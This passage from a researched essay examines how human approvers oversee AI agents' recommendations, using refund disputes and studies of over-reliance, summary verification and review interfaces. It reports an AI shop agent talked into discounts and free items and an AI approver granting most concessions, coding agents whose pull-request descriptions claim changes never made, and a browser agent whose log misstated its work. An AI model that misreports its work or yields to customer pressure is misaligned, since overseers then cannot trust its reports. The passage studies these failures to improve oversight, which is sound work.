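An agent could offer two options instead of one recommendation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this with members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small model that is now out of date. They chose questions where the model's confidence was low, covering facts, science, long texts and detecting deception. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own answer.

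In a separate condition, the model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks. People answered the subtasks where the model had low confidence, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows accuracy on 122 test questions.

| | Unaided | Two suggested answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

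Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance.

The suggestions didn't make people less accurate when the model was wrong, though, partly because they got most of those questions wrong unaided. The 12-point difference between the two gains is also uncertain, with a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals giving a range of about −2 to +26. The results fit the idea that people struggle to reject bad suggestions, but they don't establish that the two gains differed.

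People also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. An agent that writes "approve the refund or offer a warranty repair" may therefore be recommending the refund in practice.

Subtasks didn't produce the same asymmetry. Accuracy fell 7.7 points when the model was right and rose 1.2 points when it was wrong, and neither change was significant. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they didn't see its answers directly, but the interface did show the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. A simpler explanation is that subtasks didn't improve accuracy overall, so there was no gain that could differ between the two cases.

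The final answers to the deception questions were never correct. The model had divided up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A refund agent could make the same mistake by asking an approver about the delivery date, the price and the leak, but not about whether anyone had promised an extension.

### The shop agent and its AI boss

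Project Vend is more like a refund queue, except that the approver was another AI. In the first phase, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. Staff persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. After a customer questioned the codes, the agent announced a plan to eliminate them, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash to manage the shop agent. The CEO agent set sales targets and told the shop agent that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval.

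The CEO agent refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%. After its introduction, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A 20% discount on a $50 item costs the shop $10, whereas a refund costs it the full $50. A manager who looked only at discounts would have missed the refunds and thought the new approver was working. Anthropic says the refunds and credits gave up the revenue entirely, and that the business may have started making money in spite of the CEO agent.

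This shows that an approval step can leave generous concessions in place or change their form. It doesn't show how much the shop agent's recommendations mattered, for several reasons:

- The approver was the same underlying model as the shop agent and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law banned it. A human approver might have refused far more of the requests for leniency.
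- Nobody sent the CEO agent the same requests without the shop agent's support, so there's no way to separate the effect of the request from that of the facts.
- A high approval rate isn't proof of error. Some customers may have deserved their refunds, and the shop agent may have stopped sending weak requests once it had a boss.
- Other things changed too. The shop agent got better tools and instructions, and staff grew tired of pressing it for deals. The shop also expanded to more locations, and more sales would normally bring more refunds.

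Anthropic found it more useful to make the shop agent follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before making an offer. The equivalent for a refund would be requiring the agent to search for the alleged promise before it can recommend anything.

### When recommendations help

Approvers don't always follow advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyzes a randomized trial in which giving judges an algorithm's assessment of defendants had little overall effect on bail decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a lab study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also reports that judges in one trial followed recommendations 70% of the time, though they would presumably have made many of the same decisions anyway.

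Overriding a recommendation can also make a decision worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If an agent is usually right about refunds, an approver who overrules it on a hunch will often add a mistake.

Recommendations can also save time, but not reliably. The emergency providers took about as long with recommendations as without them. In *World of ScoreCraft*, an experiment on classifying sleep recordings, technologists took slightly longer with recommendations, and took longest when the recommendations were wrong. In a refund queue, much of the time saved may come from approvers not opening the record.

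Whether recommendations reduce mistakes overall depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often approvers notice:

Wrong decisions = (correct recommendations × share the approver overrides) + (wrong recommendations × share the approver accepts)

Suppose a company's approvers would get 150 of 1,000 requests wrong without recommendations. An agent then recommends a decision for each request and is wrong in 100 cases. If the approvers catch 40 of those errors and override 2% of the 900 correct recommendations, they make 60 + 18 = 78 wrong decisions, so the recommendations cut mistakes almost in half. The table shows the totals for other combinations.

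| Agent's error rate | Approvers catch 20% | Approvers catch 40% | Approvers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 49 | 39 |
| 10% | 98 | 78 | 58 |
| 25% | 215 | 165 | 115 |

If the agent's error rate is 25%, approvers have to catch about 46% of its errors to get back to 150 wrong decisions. If the error rate is 10%, recommendations help even when approvers catch none of the errors, with 118 wrong decisions. But in that case the company would do better to let the agent decide alone, which would produce 100.

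An average error rate can hide the effect of persuasion. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 customers are especially persuasive, and that 46 of the agent's 100 errors concern them. Approvers still catch 40% of errors, and without recommendations they would get 15% of cases wrong in either group. With recommendations, wrong decisions rise from 15 to about 29 for the persuasive customers and fall from 135 to about 49 for the other 900. A company that looks only at the total would see wrong decisions fall from 150 to 78 and miss that they had nearly doubled among the customers most able to exploit the agent's advice.

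The share of errors that approvers catch is the hardest number to estimate. The emergency providers were right about half the time when they saw wrong advice, but they had heard the facts separately, from a narrator. The pathologists could look at the image, and the Kentucky judges heard about the case from a court officer. A refund approver may get both the facts and the advice from the same agent, and would then have little chance of catching an error without opening the record.

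## Letting approvers check the summary against the record

If the approval screen shows each statement about a dispute next to the part of the record it is based on, the approver can check the few facts that decide the case without reading the rest of the record.

The most detailed screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues quotes the user's original restriction word for word and takes the details of the pending action from a recorder that does not use the agent's own description. It also links its statement about the consequences to the logged events it is based on, and marks missing evidence as missing.

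### A screen for the coffee-machine dispute

In the coffee machine case, the top of the screen could show facts that software copies straight from the company's systems: a $240 refund requested on day 41, two goodwill refunds this year, and one email from the customer in the first 30 days. Below these, the screen could show a row for each way the request could qualify under the policy.

| Policy (one is enough) | Customer's claim | What the record shows | Status | Link opens |
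|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | None | Request came on day 41 | Not met | Delivery record |
| Customer reported the fault within 30 days | Machine leaked from the first week | Only contact was the day-12 email, about a missing part | Leak unchecked; no report found | The email |
| Staff promised an exception | Staff promised an extension | No promise in chats, emails or account notes; phone calls may be missing | Searched, not found | Customer's message and search results |

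The copied data prevents errors about anything the company already knows. The agent doesn't write these lines, so it can't leave out the goodwill refunds or describe day 41 as "only 11 days past", however persuasive the customer was.

The status column exposes claims that the agent has presented as facts. The sympathetic summary stated that "the machine leaked", but the column shows that only the customer has said so. A company could have a second program assign these labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a system that splits a summary into single claims, searches the sources for evidence on each, and has a model mark the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.

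This method needs a change before it would suit a refund queue. When the system splits up a sentence, it keeps phrases such as "the customer says", which is right for testing whether a summary is faithful. But "the customer says staff promised an extension" then counts as fully supported because the customer did say it, and an approver who saw a green mark might think the company had confirmed the promise. The label should instead show whether anything other than the customer's word supports the claim.

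"Unchecked" is also too vague if it covers both an agent that never looked for a promise and one that looked and found nothing. Finding nothing isn't a contradiction, since a staff member may have made the promise by phone. "Contradicted" would fit if the customer had claimed that the day-12 email reported the leak.

Links from the summary to the record help approvers catch statements that are true but misleading. An approver might read "Customer contacted us on day 12" to mean that the customer reported the leak that day, but the linked email shows only that the customer got in touch. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes an existing interface, Traceable Texts, that connects phrases in an AI summary to the matching phrases in the source. The paper also proposes helping readers judge how exactly a source supports a claim. The Home Office's asylum summaries lacked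 references like these, and users missed them.

Placing the policy beside the facts makes that difference harder to overlook, because the approver reads "reported the fault within 30 days" next to "missing part". This layout also has no row for the new baby or the threatened review.

### Facts the summary never mentions

Links start from statements in the summary, so they can't lead the approver to a fact that the summary leaves out. In the reversed version of the dispute, the day-12 email did report the leak and the agent overlooked it. The approver could click on the customer's claim, the search for a promise and the earlier refunds, and find every statement accurate. The approver would then probably deny a refund that the customer was owed, with more confidence than before.

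A required field is based on the policy instead. If the agent has to fill in "first report of the fault" before it can send the request, and it overlooks an email reporting the fault, the field will either be blank or contain the word "none". The approver can see a blank and can check "none" against the list of contacts. If software fills in that list from the email system, the overlooked email appears on the screen whatever the agent writes.

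*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a prototype that compares a summary of sworn testimony with a separate list of key facts and highlights any that the summary omits. Without such a list, a lawyer would struggle to find omissions. For refunds, the refund policy already supplies part of the list.

A form with required fields can't supply all the information an approver needs. If a manufacturer recalled a coffee machine after the form was written, the form would have no field for the recall. An agent could also enter "none" without searching, and a company that added a field after every mistake would end up with a form that nobody reads. The argument for required fields also rests mainly on reasoning, so it would be worth testing them against links to the record in a real queue.

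The experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how little readers can learn about a whole collection of sources from links. Eighteen people answered ten questions about summaries of 60 news articles. The links and labels were always the same, but the articles appeared either in a plain list or in one of two map-like layouts. Participants answered an average of 6.3 questions correctly with the list and 8.6 with either map.

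The difference was largest when people had to identify the topics in the articles. Of the 18 people, 14 more answered correctly with one of the maps than with the list, so at most four can have been right with the list. A refund record is much smaller than 60 articles, so a dated list of contacts with the customer would probably serve the same purpose as a map. But the approver needs some view of the record that doesn't depend on what the agent included in its summary.

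### What people caught with better screens

Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, each used by 20 people. The third and fourth contained the same facts, but only the fourth connected them to the consequence of the action.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
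| Details, user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. Hossain and colleagues estimate that organizing it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests whether or not the evidence was organized.

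People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, so part of the effect may be that they became stricter. The signal detection measures that Benk and Miller used can separate strictness from the ability to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones. If approving a harmless request counts as a hit and approving an unsafe one as a false alarm, sensitivity rises from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the linked screen, while the criterion rises from −0.75 to −0.19. People therefore needed more evidence before approving, but they also got better at telling the requests apart. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and approvers who rarely see an unsafe request may pay less attention.

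*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, participants followed the agent's work in a long log with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the cart contained only two.

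The second study added one of three shorter formats to the log:

- A flowchart showed the agent's steps. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with it.
- A written explanation linked its phrases to screenshots. They recognized 52% with this format.
- A checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, along with the assumptions the agent had made. They recognized 65%, but took about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for each of the others.

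Each format came with its own tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. The participants' comments are more informative. Those who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant liked the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Another complained that citations only let people check the path the agent had taken, and links in a refund summary have the same weakness.

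For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements, assumptions and links in one interface. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the log, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

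Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers rather than catching more errors.

What did change was how sure people felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judgment | Confidence with the log | Confidence with the new interface |
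|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People using the log were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. This would be a real loss in a refund queue, because doubt makes an approver open the record or ask a colleague.

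The check marks may be part of the problem. The researchers created them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green mark. On the coffee-machine screen, "staff promised an exception" would get a green mark because the agent had written it. A company can avoid some of these errors by basing the marks on its own data and leaving a claim unmarked when only the agent or the customer supports it.

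Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, since people who redo the work don't rely much on what it shows. Approvers with a long queue won't have time to redo each case.

### How developers check an agent's work

Software developers have some of the most experience approving agents' work, and they often don't inspect all of it even though they usually can. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the same company. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had then done. One looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between.

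The developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the agent's explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent more when they didn't know the programming language. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since reading everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The interviews don't show how many mistakes the developers missed as a result.

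A refund agent might plan to check the delivery date, search for any promise made to the customer and read the customer's emails. An approver would find this plan reassuring even if the agent never carried it out. The approval screen should therefore show where the agent actually searched and what the search returned.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which used interviews and a survey, also found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. How closely they monitor an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in it, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that frequent approval requests wear people down until they stop paying close attention. Their position paper relies on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues for its point about plans, so it doesn't independently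 confirm what Dhanorkar and colleagues found.

An experiment shows more directly how checking can fail. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks the agent's code had a defect that those checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

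In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they didn't realize what the evidence meant. One program was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not show the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

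An approver can waste effort in the same way. Opening the message in which the customer mentions a promise can only confirm that the customer mentioned it. A row that pairs the policy's requirement with the search for a promise directs the approver to check whether the case meets that requirement.

Visible failures did seem to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true drop may be smaller. If the drop is real, a red "contradicted" label would help with the request it appears on and perhaps the next one.

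### When the description doesn't match the code

Coding agents also provide evidence from ordinary work. An agent can submit a pull request, which contains a software change and a written description of it, and a person decides whether to accept the change. This resembles a refund request with a case summary, except that the reviewer can inspect the code itself.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of these requests from five agents. They scored how well each description matched the code:

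Match score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope measure checks whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type measure checks whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentioned, such as tests, and the task-type measure checks whether the wording suits the kind of task. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 requests (1.7%) scored below that.

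Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. Among accepted requests, the mismatched ones took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0. It's tempting to conclude that people catch false descriptions when they can see the work, but there are several other explanations:

- One agent dominates the result. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched requests and 82% for the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20.
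- Some requests were empty or unfinished. Reviewers would have rejected these whatever the description claimed.
- The code may have been bad as well. When Gong and colleagues sorted partial and serious mismatches by type, 45.4% were descriptions of changes the agent hadn't made. If an agent claims to have fixed a fault and hasn't, a reviewer can reject the request just because the fault is still there.
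- Mismatched requests drew fewer comments, at 0.37 per request compared with 0.64. Reviewers who noticed a false description might be expected to mention it, though some may have closed the request without a word.
- The score is rough. In a sample of 600 requests that people had labeled by hand, 74% of those it flagged were real mismatches, and it found only 55% of the real ones.

Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so a mismatch is some kind of warning sign. But the adjustment can't show whether reviewers spotted the mismatch or disliked the code.

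In 22.0% of the mismatches, the description left out significant changes, which a reviewer can still find by reading the code.

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied the style of the descriptions rather than their accuracy. They used 33,596 requests from the same collection, so the two studies overlap heavily. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists. Reviewers accepted 82.6% of its requests, and the median time for settled requests was about a minute. Copilot had an acceptance rate of 43.0% and a median time of 13 hours.

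Layout may have had little to do with this. Codex also made smaller changes, and with only five agents it's hard to separate the effect of an agent's style from the quality of its code. Cursor, another coding agent, wrote mostly plain text and drew the largest share of negative comments, but had the second-highest acceptance rate, at 65.2%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that structured descriptions are associated with faster reviews but don't guarantee acceptance.

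Approval speed is an ambiguous sign of how well reviewers check requests, because a clear layout can help a reviewer find the relevant facts sooner or make the request look so orderly that the reviewer doesn't check it. A minute is very little time to read code, although some developers may have read it before the agent submitted the request. A tidy refund screen could likewise speed up approvals without anyone opening the day-12 email.

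## Showing both sides, delaying the recommendation and using a second writer

A screen with good links to the record can still show only the agent's argument for one outcome. A company could have the agent set out the case for each option without choosing one, or hide the agent's advice until the approver has formed a view. It could also have a separate model that had no contact with the customer write the summary.

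### Evidence for each option, with no recommendation

Many AI systems recommend a decision and explain why it's right. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each plausible option and leaves the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a tool for diagnosing skin cancer. The tool filters out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma, and shows what supports and contradicts each. Miller argues that people will fixate less on one answer if the system doesn't recommend one.

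For the coffee machine, the approver might see this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $240 | Customer says the machine leaked from the first week and that staff promised an extension | Request came on day 41; no promise on file; day-12 email was about a missing part; two goodwill refunds this year |
| Warranty repair | Remedy under the policy | Customer wants a refund; leak not confirmed |

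Counting the entries would be a poor way to decide, because some facts matter more than others. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI that scores each fact:

Weight of evidence = log [P(fact | option is right) ÷ P(fact | option is wrong)]

The same formula works for a disputed claim, such as the staff promise. Suppose 80% of customers who received a promise mention it, and 20% of those who didn't receive one claim it anyway. The customer's claim then multiplies the odds of a real promise by 4, a weight of +0.60 in base-10 logarithms. If staff log 90% of their promises, finding no record multiplies the odds by 0.1, a weight of −1. Together, the two facts multiply the odds by 0.4, assuming they are otherwise unrelated. Although each side has one fact, a promise is less likely than before. Few companies would know these percentages, so the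 approver has to judge the weights.

Le and colleagues tested the design on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction. A third group saw only the evidence for the AI's prediction, not the prediction itself.

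| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for every price | Evidence for a hidden prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 73.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Disagreed with a correct prediction | 17.8% | 24.4% | 41.3% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes | 18.6 minutes |

People given evidence for every price also made slightly better judgments than the other groups. Their average Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better), was 0.27, compared with 0.29 for those who saw the prediction.

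*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find that evaluative AI improved people's estimates. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI help. Their estimates were measured by Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Scores averaged 0.173 with only a recommendation, 0.200 with no help and 0.230 with evaluative AI. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse.

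Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's evaluative AI group had to click to see each side. Only 57 of that group's 91 members opened both sides every time. Another group in Kornowicz's experiment saw the evidence automatically and scored 0.185, although this difference could also be due to chance.

How often the AI was wrong may matter more. In a yes-or-no decision, disagreeing with a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. On that basis, the figures from Le and colleagues roughly imply that showing evidence without a recommendation avoids about 21 mistakes per 100 wrong recommendations but adds about 7 per 100 correct ones. It therefore reduces mistakes overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. Kornowicz's AI was wrong in 5 of 20 cases (25%), so a result near zero isn't surprising.

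In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests, the agent was wrong about 100. At the rates Le and colleagues found, approvers would make about 234 wrong decisions if they saw the agent's recommendations and 273 if they saw only the evidence. But for the 100 especially persuasive customers, where the agent was wrong 46 times, hiding the recommendation would reduce wrong decisions from about 44 to 38. These totals are only illustrative, because the rates come from amateurs guessing house prices. Still, they suggest that a company would gain most by hiding the recommendation in disputes where persuasion is most likely to have misled the agent.

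Showing both sides may not offset the influence of a recommendation that stays on the screen. In Benk and Miller's experiment, one group received a recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations. Their evidence threshold was 0.21 lower than that of people working alone, about the same drop as with a recommendation alone. In the coffee-machine dispute, the line "Recommendation: approve as a one-time exception" could have much the same effect under a balanced table as under a sympathetic summary.

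Approvers may also use the table instead of the record. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the individual's characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. The evidence can also mislead. For one house in a follow-up experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and all the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high. If the agent overlooks an email that reports the leak, both columns of the refund table will be wrong in the same way.

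Sporsem and colleagues explain that Miller intended evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that don't come up often. Most refund requests are minor and routine, so the design probably suits expensive or disputed exceptions better than every request in the queue.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version that also ranks the options. Each piece of evidence gets a starting weight and supports or attacks an option or another piece of evidence, and a formula combines these into a strength for each option. The approver could challenge any part, for example by lowering the weight of the alleged promise. The proposal is untested and has two drawbacks for refunds. First, a ranking with the refund at the top is effectively a recommendation. Second, under one of the proposed principles, adding evidence for an option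 can never lower its rank, so a customer who keeps making new claims can only gain unless unverified claims are given little or no weight.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A company that wants to keep the recommendation can show it later. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's answer and makes the user think first. Le and colleagues list four versions from earlier research:

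- The user sees the recommendation only on request.
- The user makes a decision, sees the recommendation and can then change the decision.
- The recommendation appears after a 30-second wait.
- The user sees the AI's explanation but never its recommendation.

The third group in the house-price experiment saw evidence without being told which price it supported. They followed wrong predictions about as rarely as people who saw evidence for every price, but they went against correct predictions 41% of the time. Many ignored the evidence, probably because they couldn't tell which price it favored. Doing the same with refunds would mean showing the agent's reasons without saying whether they favor approval, which seems a bad idea.

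Recording a provisional decision is more promising. In the coffee-machine dispute, the approver could read the policy and the copied facts, choose "warranty repair", and only then see that the agent recommends a refund. But if the approver has already read the agent's sympathetic summary, the provisional decision may reflect the agent's view.

Sporsem and colleagues followed a hospital project in which an AI estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. The developers could show clinicians the estimate only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The clinicians came to trust the system because they could check its predictions against their own assessments. The study covered nine infants and three clinicians, and the researchers examined trust but not whether decisions improved.

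People can still follow bad advice after giving their own answer first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' unaided answers with their final answers after help from a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. They also adopted correct advice more often when it came with a citation, 77% of the time compared with 34%.

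The participants themselves rated whether a source supported the advice, so physicians who already found the advice convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Even so, the result suggests a risk for refund screens. An approver who had provisionally chosen a repair might switch to the agent's recommendation if the agent wrote "customer contacted us on day 12" and linked to the email, especially if the approver didn't open it.

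People who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation can also become too attached to their own answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first used the AI's advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

An agent could comment on the approver's reasoning instead of giving its own verdict. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested this with 21 people choosing investments. In one version, participants explained their plan in writing and the AI inserted feedback into their text. In the other, the AI recommended investments. Writing first led to slightly better outcomes but took more mental effort, while the recommendations gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which version they preferred.

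For the coffee machine, an approver might write "Refuse: no fault reported within 30 days", and the agent could add that the customer also says staff made a promise, which would be a separate ground for a refund. This would help an approver who had overlooked part of the policy, but not if the agent had also missed the relevant email.

Another option is to ask reviewers set questions, though the wording may matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

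People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Over-reliance differed significantly only between these two groups. Neither group differed reliably from people who were asked no question, so the raw comparison doesn't show that asking about assumptions helps.

A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that the odds of an accurate judgment were less than half as high for people asked about assumptions as for people who answered no question. It also found higher accuracy on the tasks with errors. Both findings run in the opposite direction to the raw figures. This could be because the analysis accidentally modeled inaccurate judgments instead of accurate ones, but the published results don't show whether it did.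 If it did, the assumptions question helped, and the evidence for that is stronger than the raw comparison suggests.

Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't measurably reduce over-reliance. A company therefore shouldn't choose a question just because its approvers find it helpful.

In the coffee-machine dispute, an assumptions question would be "What must be true for this refund to fit the policy?" The approver could answer "staff promised an extension" and then look for proof. A what-if question would be "What if there was no promise?" Either could work here, but the company should write the options itself, because the refund agent could leave out the assumption that decides the case. In the experiment, GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the assumptions that participants chose from.

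All of these designs can slow decisions. Kornowicz's evaluative AI group spent about 10.5 seconds longer per decision than the group given only a recommendation, which would add almost three hours to 1,000 requests. A compulsory 30-second wait would add more than eight hours, and the approver might spend the wait on something other than the request.

### A writer who never spoke to the customer

A separate model that never talked to the customer could write the case summary from the finished record. It would not be replying to anyone and would have no earlier messages of its own to stay consistent with. In the Reddit experiment by Li and colleagues, models criticized the same conduct more readily when they judged a narrator than when they answered the user, which is some reason to expect a plainer summary from a separate model.

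A second model writing the summary would still read the customer's messages, including the mention of a new baby, the threat to post a review and any instruction hidden in the chat. It would also read the first agent's replies. If that agent wrote "I'm so sorry your machine has been leaking since the first week", the second model could take the apology as confirmation of the leak.

The second writer could also miss whatever the first agent missed. If the first agent never searched for a promise or opened the day-12 email, that information won't be in its transcript. The company should give the second model the emails, account notes and delivery data directly. It could also have the model extract the customer's claims from the chat in neutral wording before writing anything, which might reduce the emotional pressure.

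Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI voted on factual claims with mixed evidence, for which the correct answer was "conflicting". In 27 cases, the majority chose one side anyway. All three models chose the same side in 14 of these, and in the other 13, two outvoted one that had declined to take a side. A second writer can catch some errors but will share others, as Anthropic's shop agent and its AI boss did.

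One writer could make the strongest honest case for the refund and another the strongest honest case against it. This could help most with omissions. In the reversed version of the dispute, where the day-12 email did report the leak, the writer arguing for the customer would have a reason to open every email from the first 30 days.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each question with GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading both made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall, so it may have made them less accurate when the model was right. The same model wrote both arguments and then talked to the participant, so the experiment tested two-sided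 arguments but not independent writers.

Showing only one advocate's case looks riskier. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was often wrong. Judges agreed more often with more capable models, which made the judges less accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model increased reliance on an AI's predictions without improving average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable. If an approver has time to read only one of two summaries, the company might be better off showing a single plain one.

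Paired summaries can also make a clear case look close. The coffee-machine refund has no verified ground under the shop's policy, but the writer arguing for it could still produce a fluent paragraph about an unlogged phone call. Two summaries of equal length would suggest to the approver that the choice is difficult. Each writer should therefore have to cite a record for every factual statement, and be allowed to write "no verified ground found".

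The case for a separate writer still rests mostly on reasoning from these other settings. A company could test it by having the original agent and a separate model summarize the same disputes, then giving each version to different approvers.

### When a balanced list leads to one-sided advice

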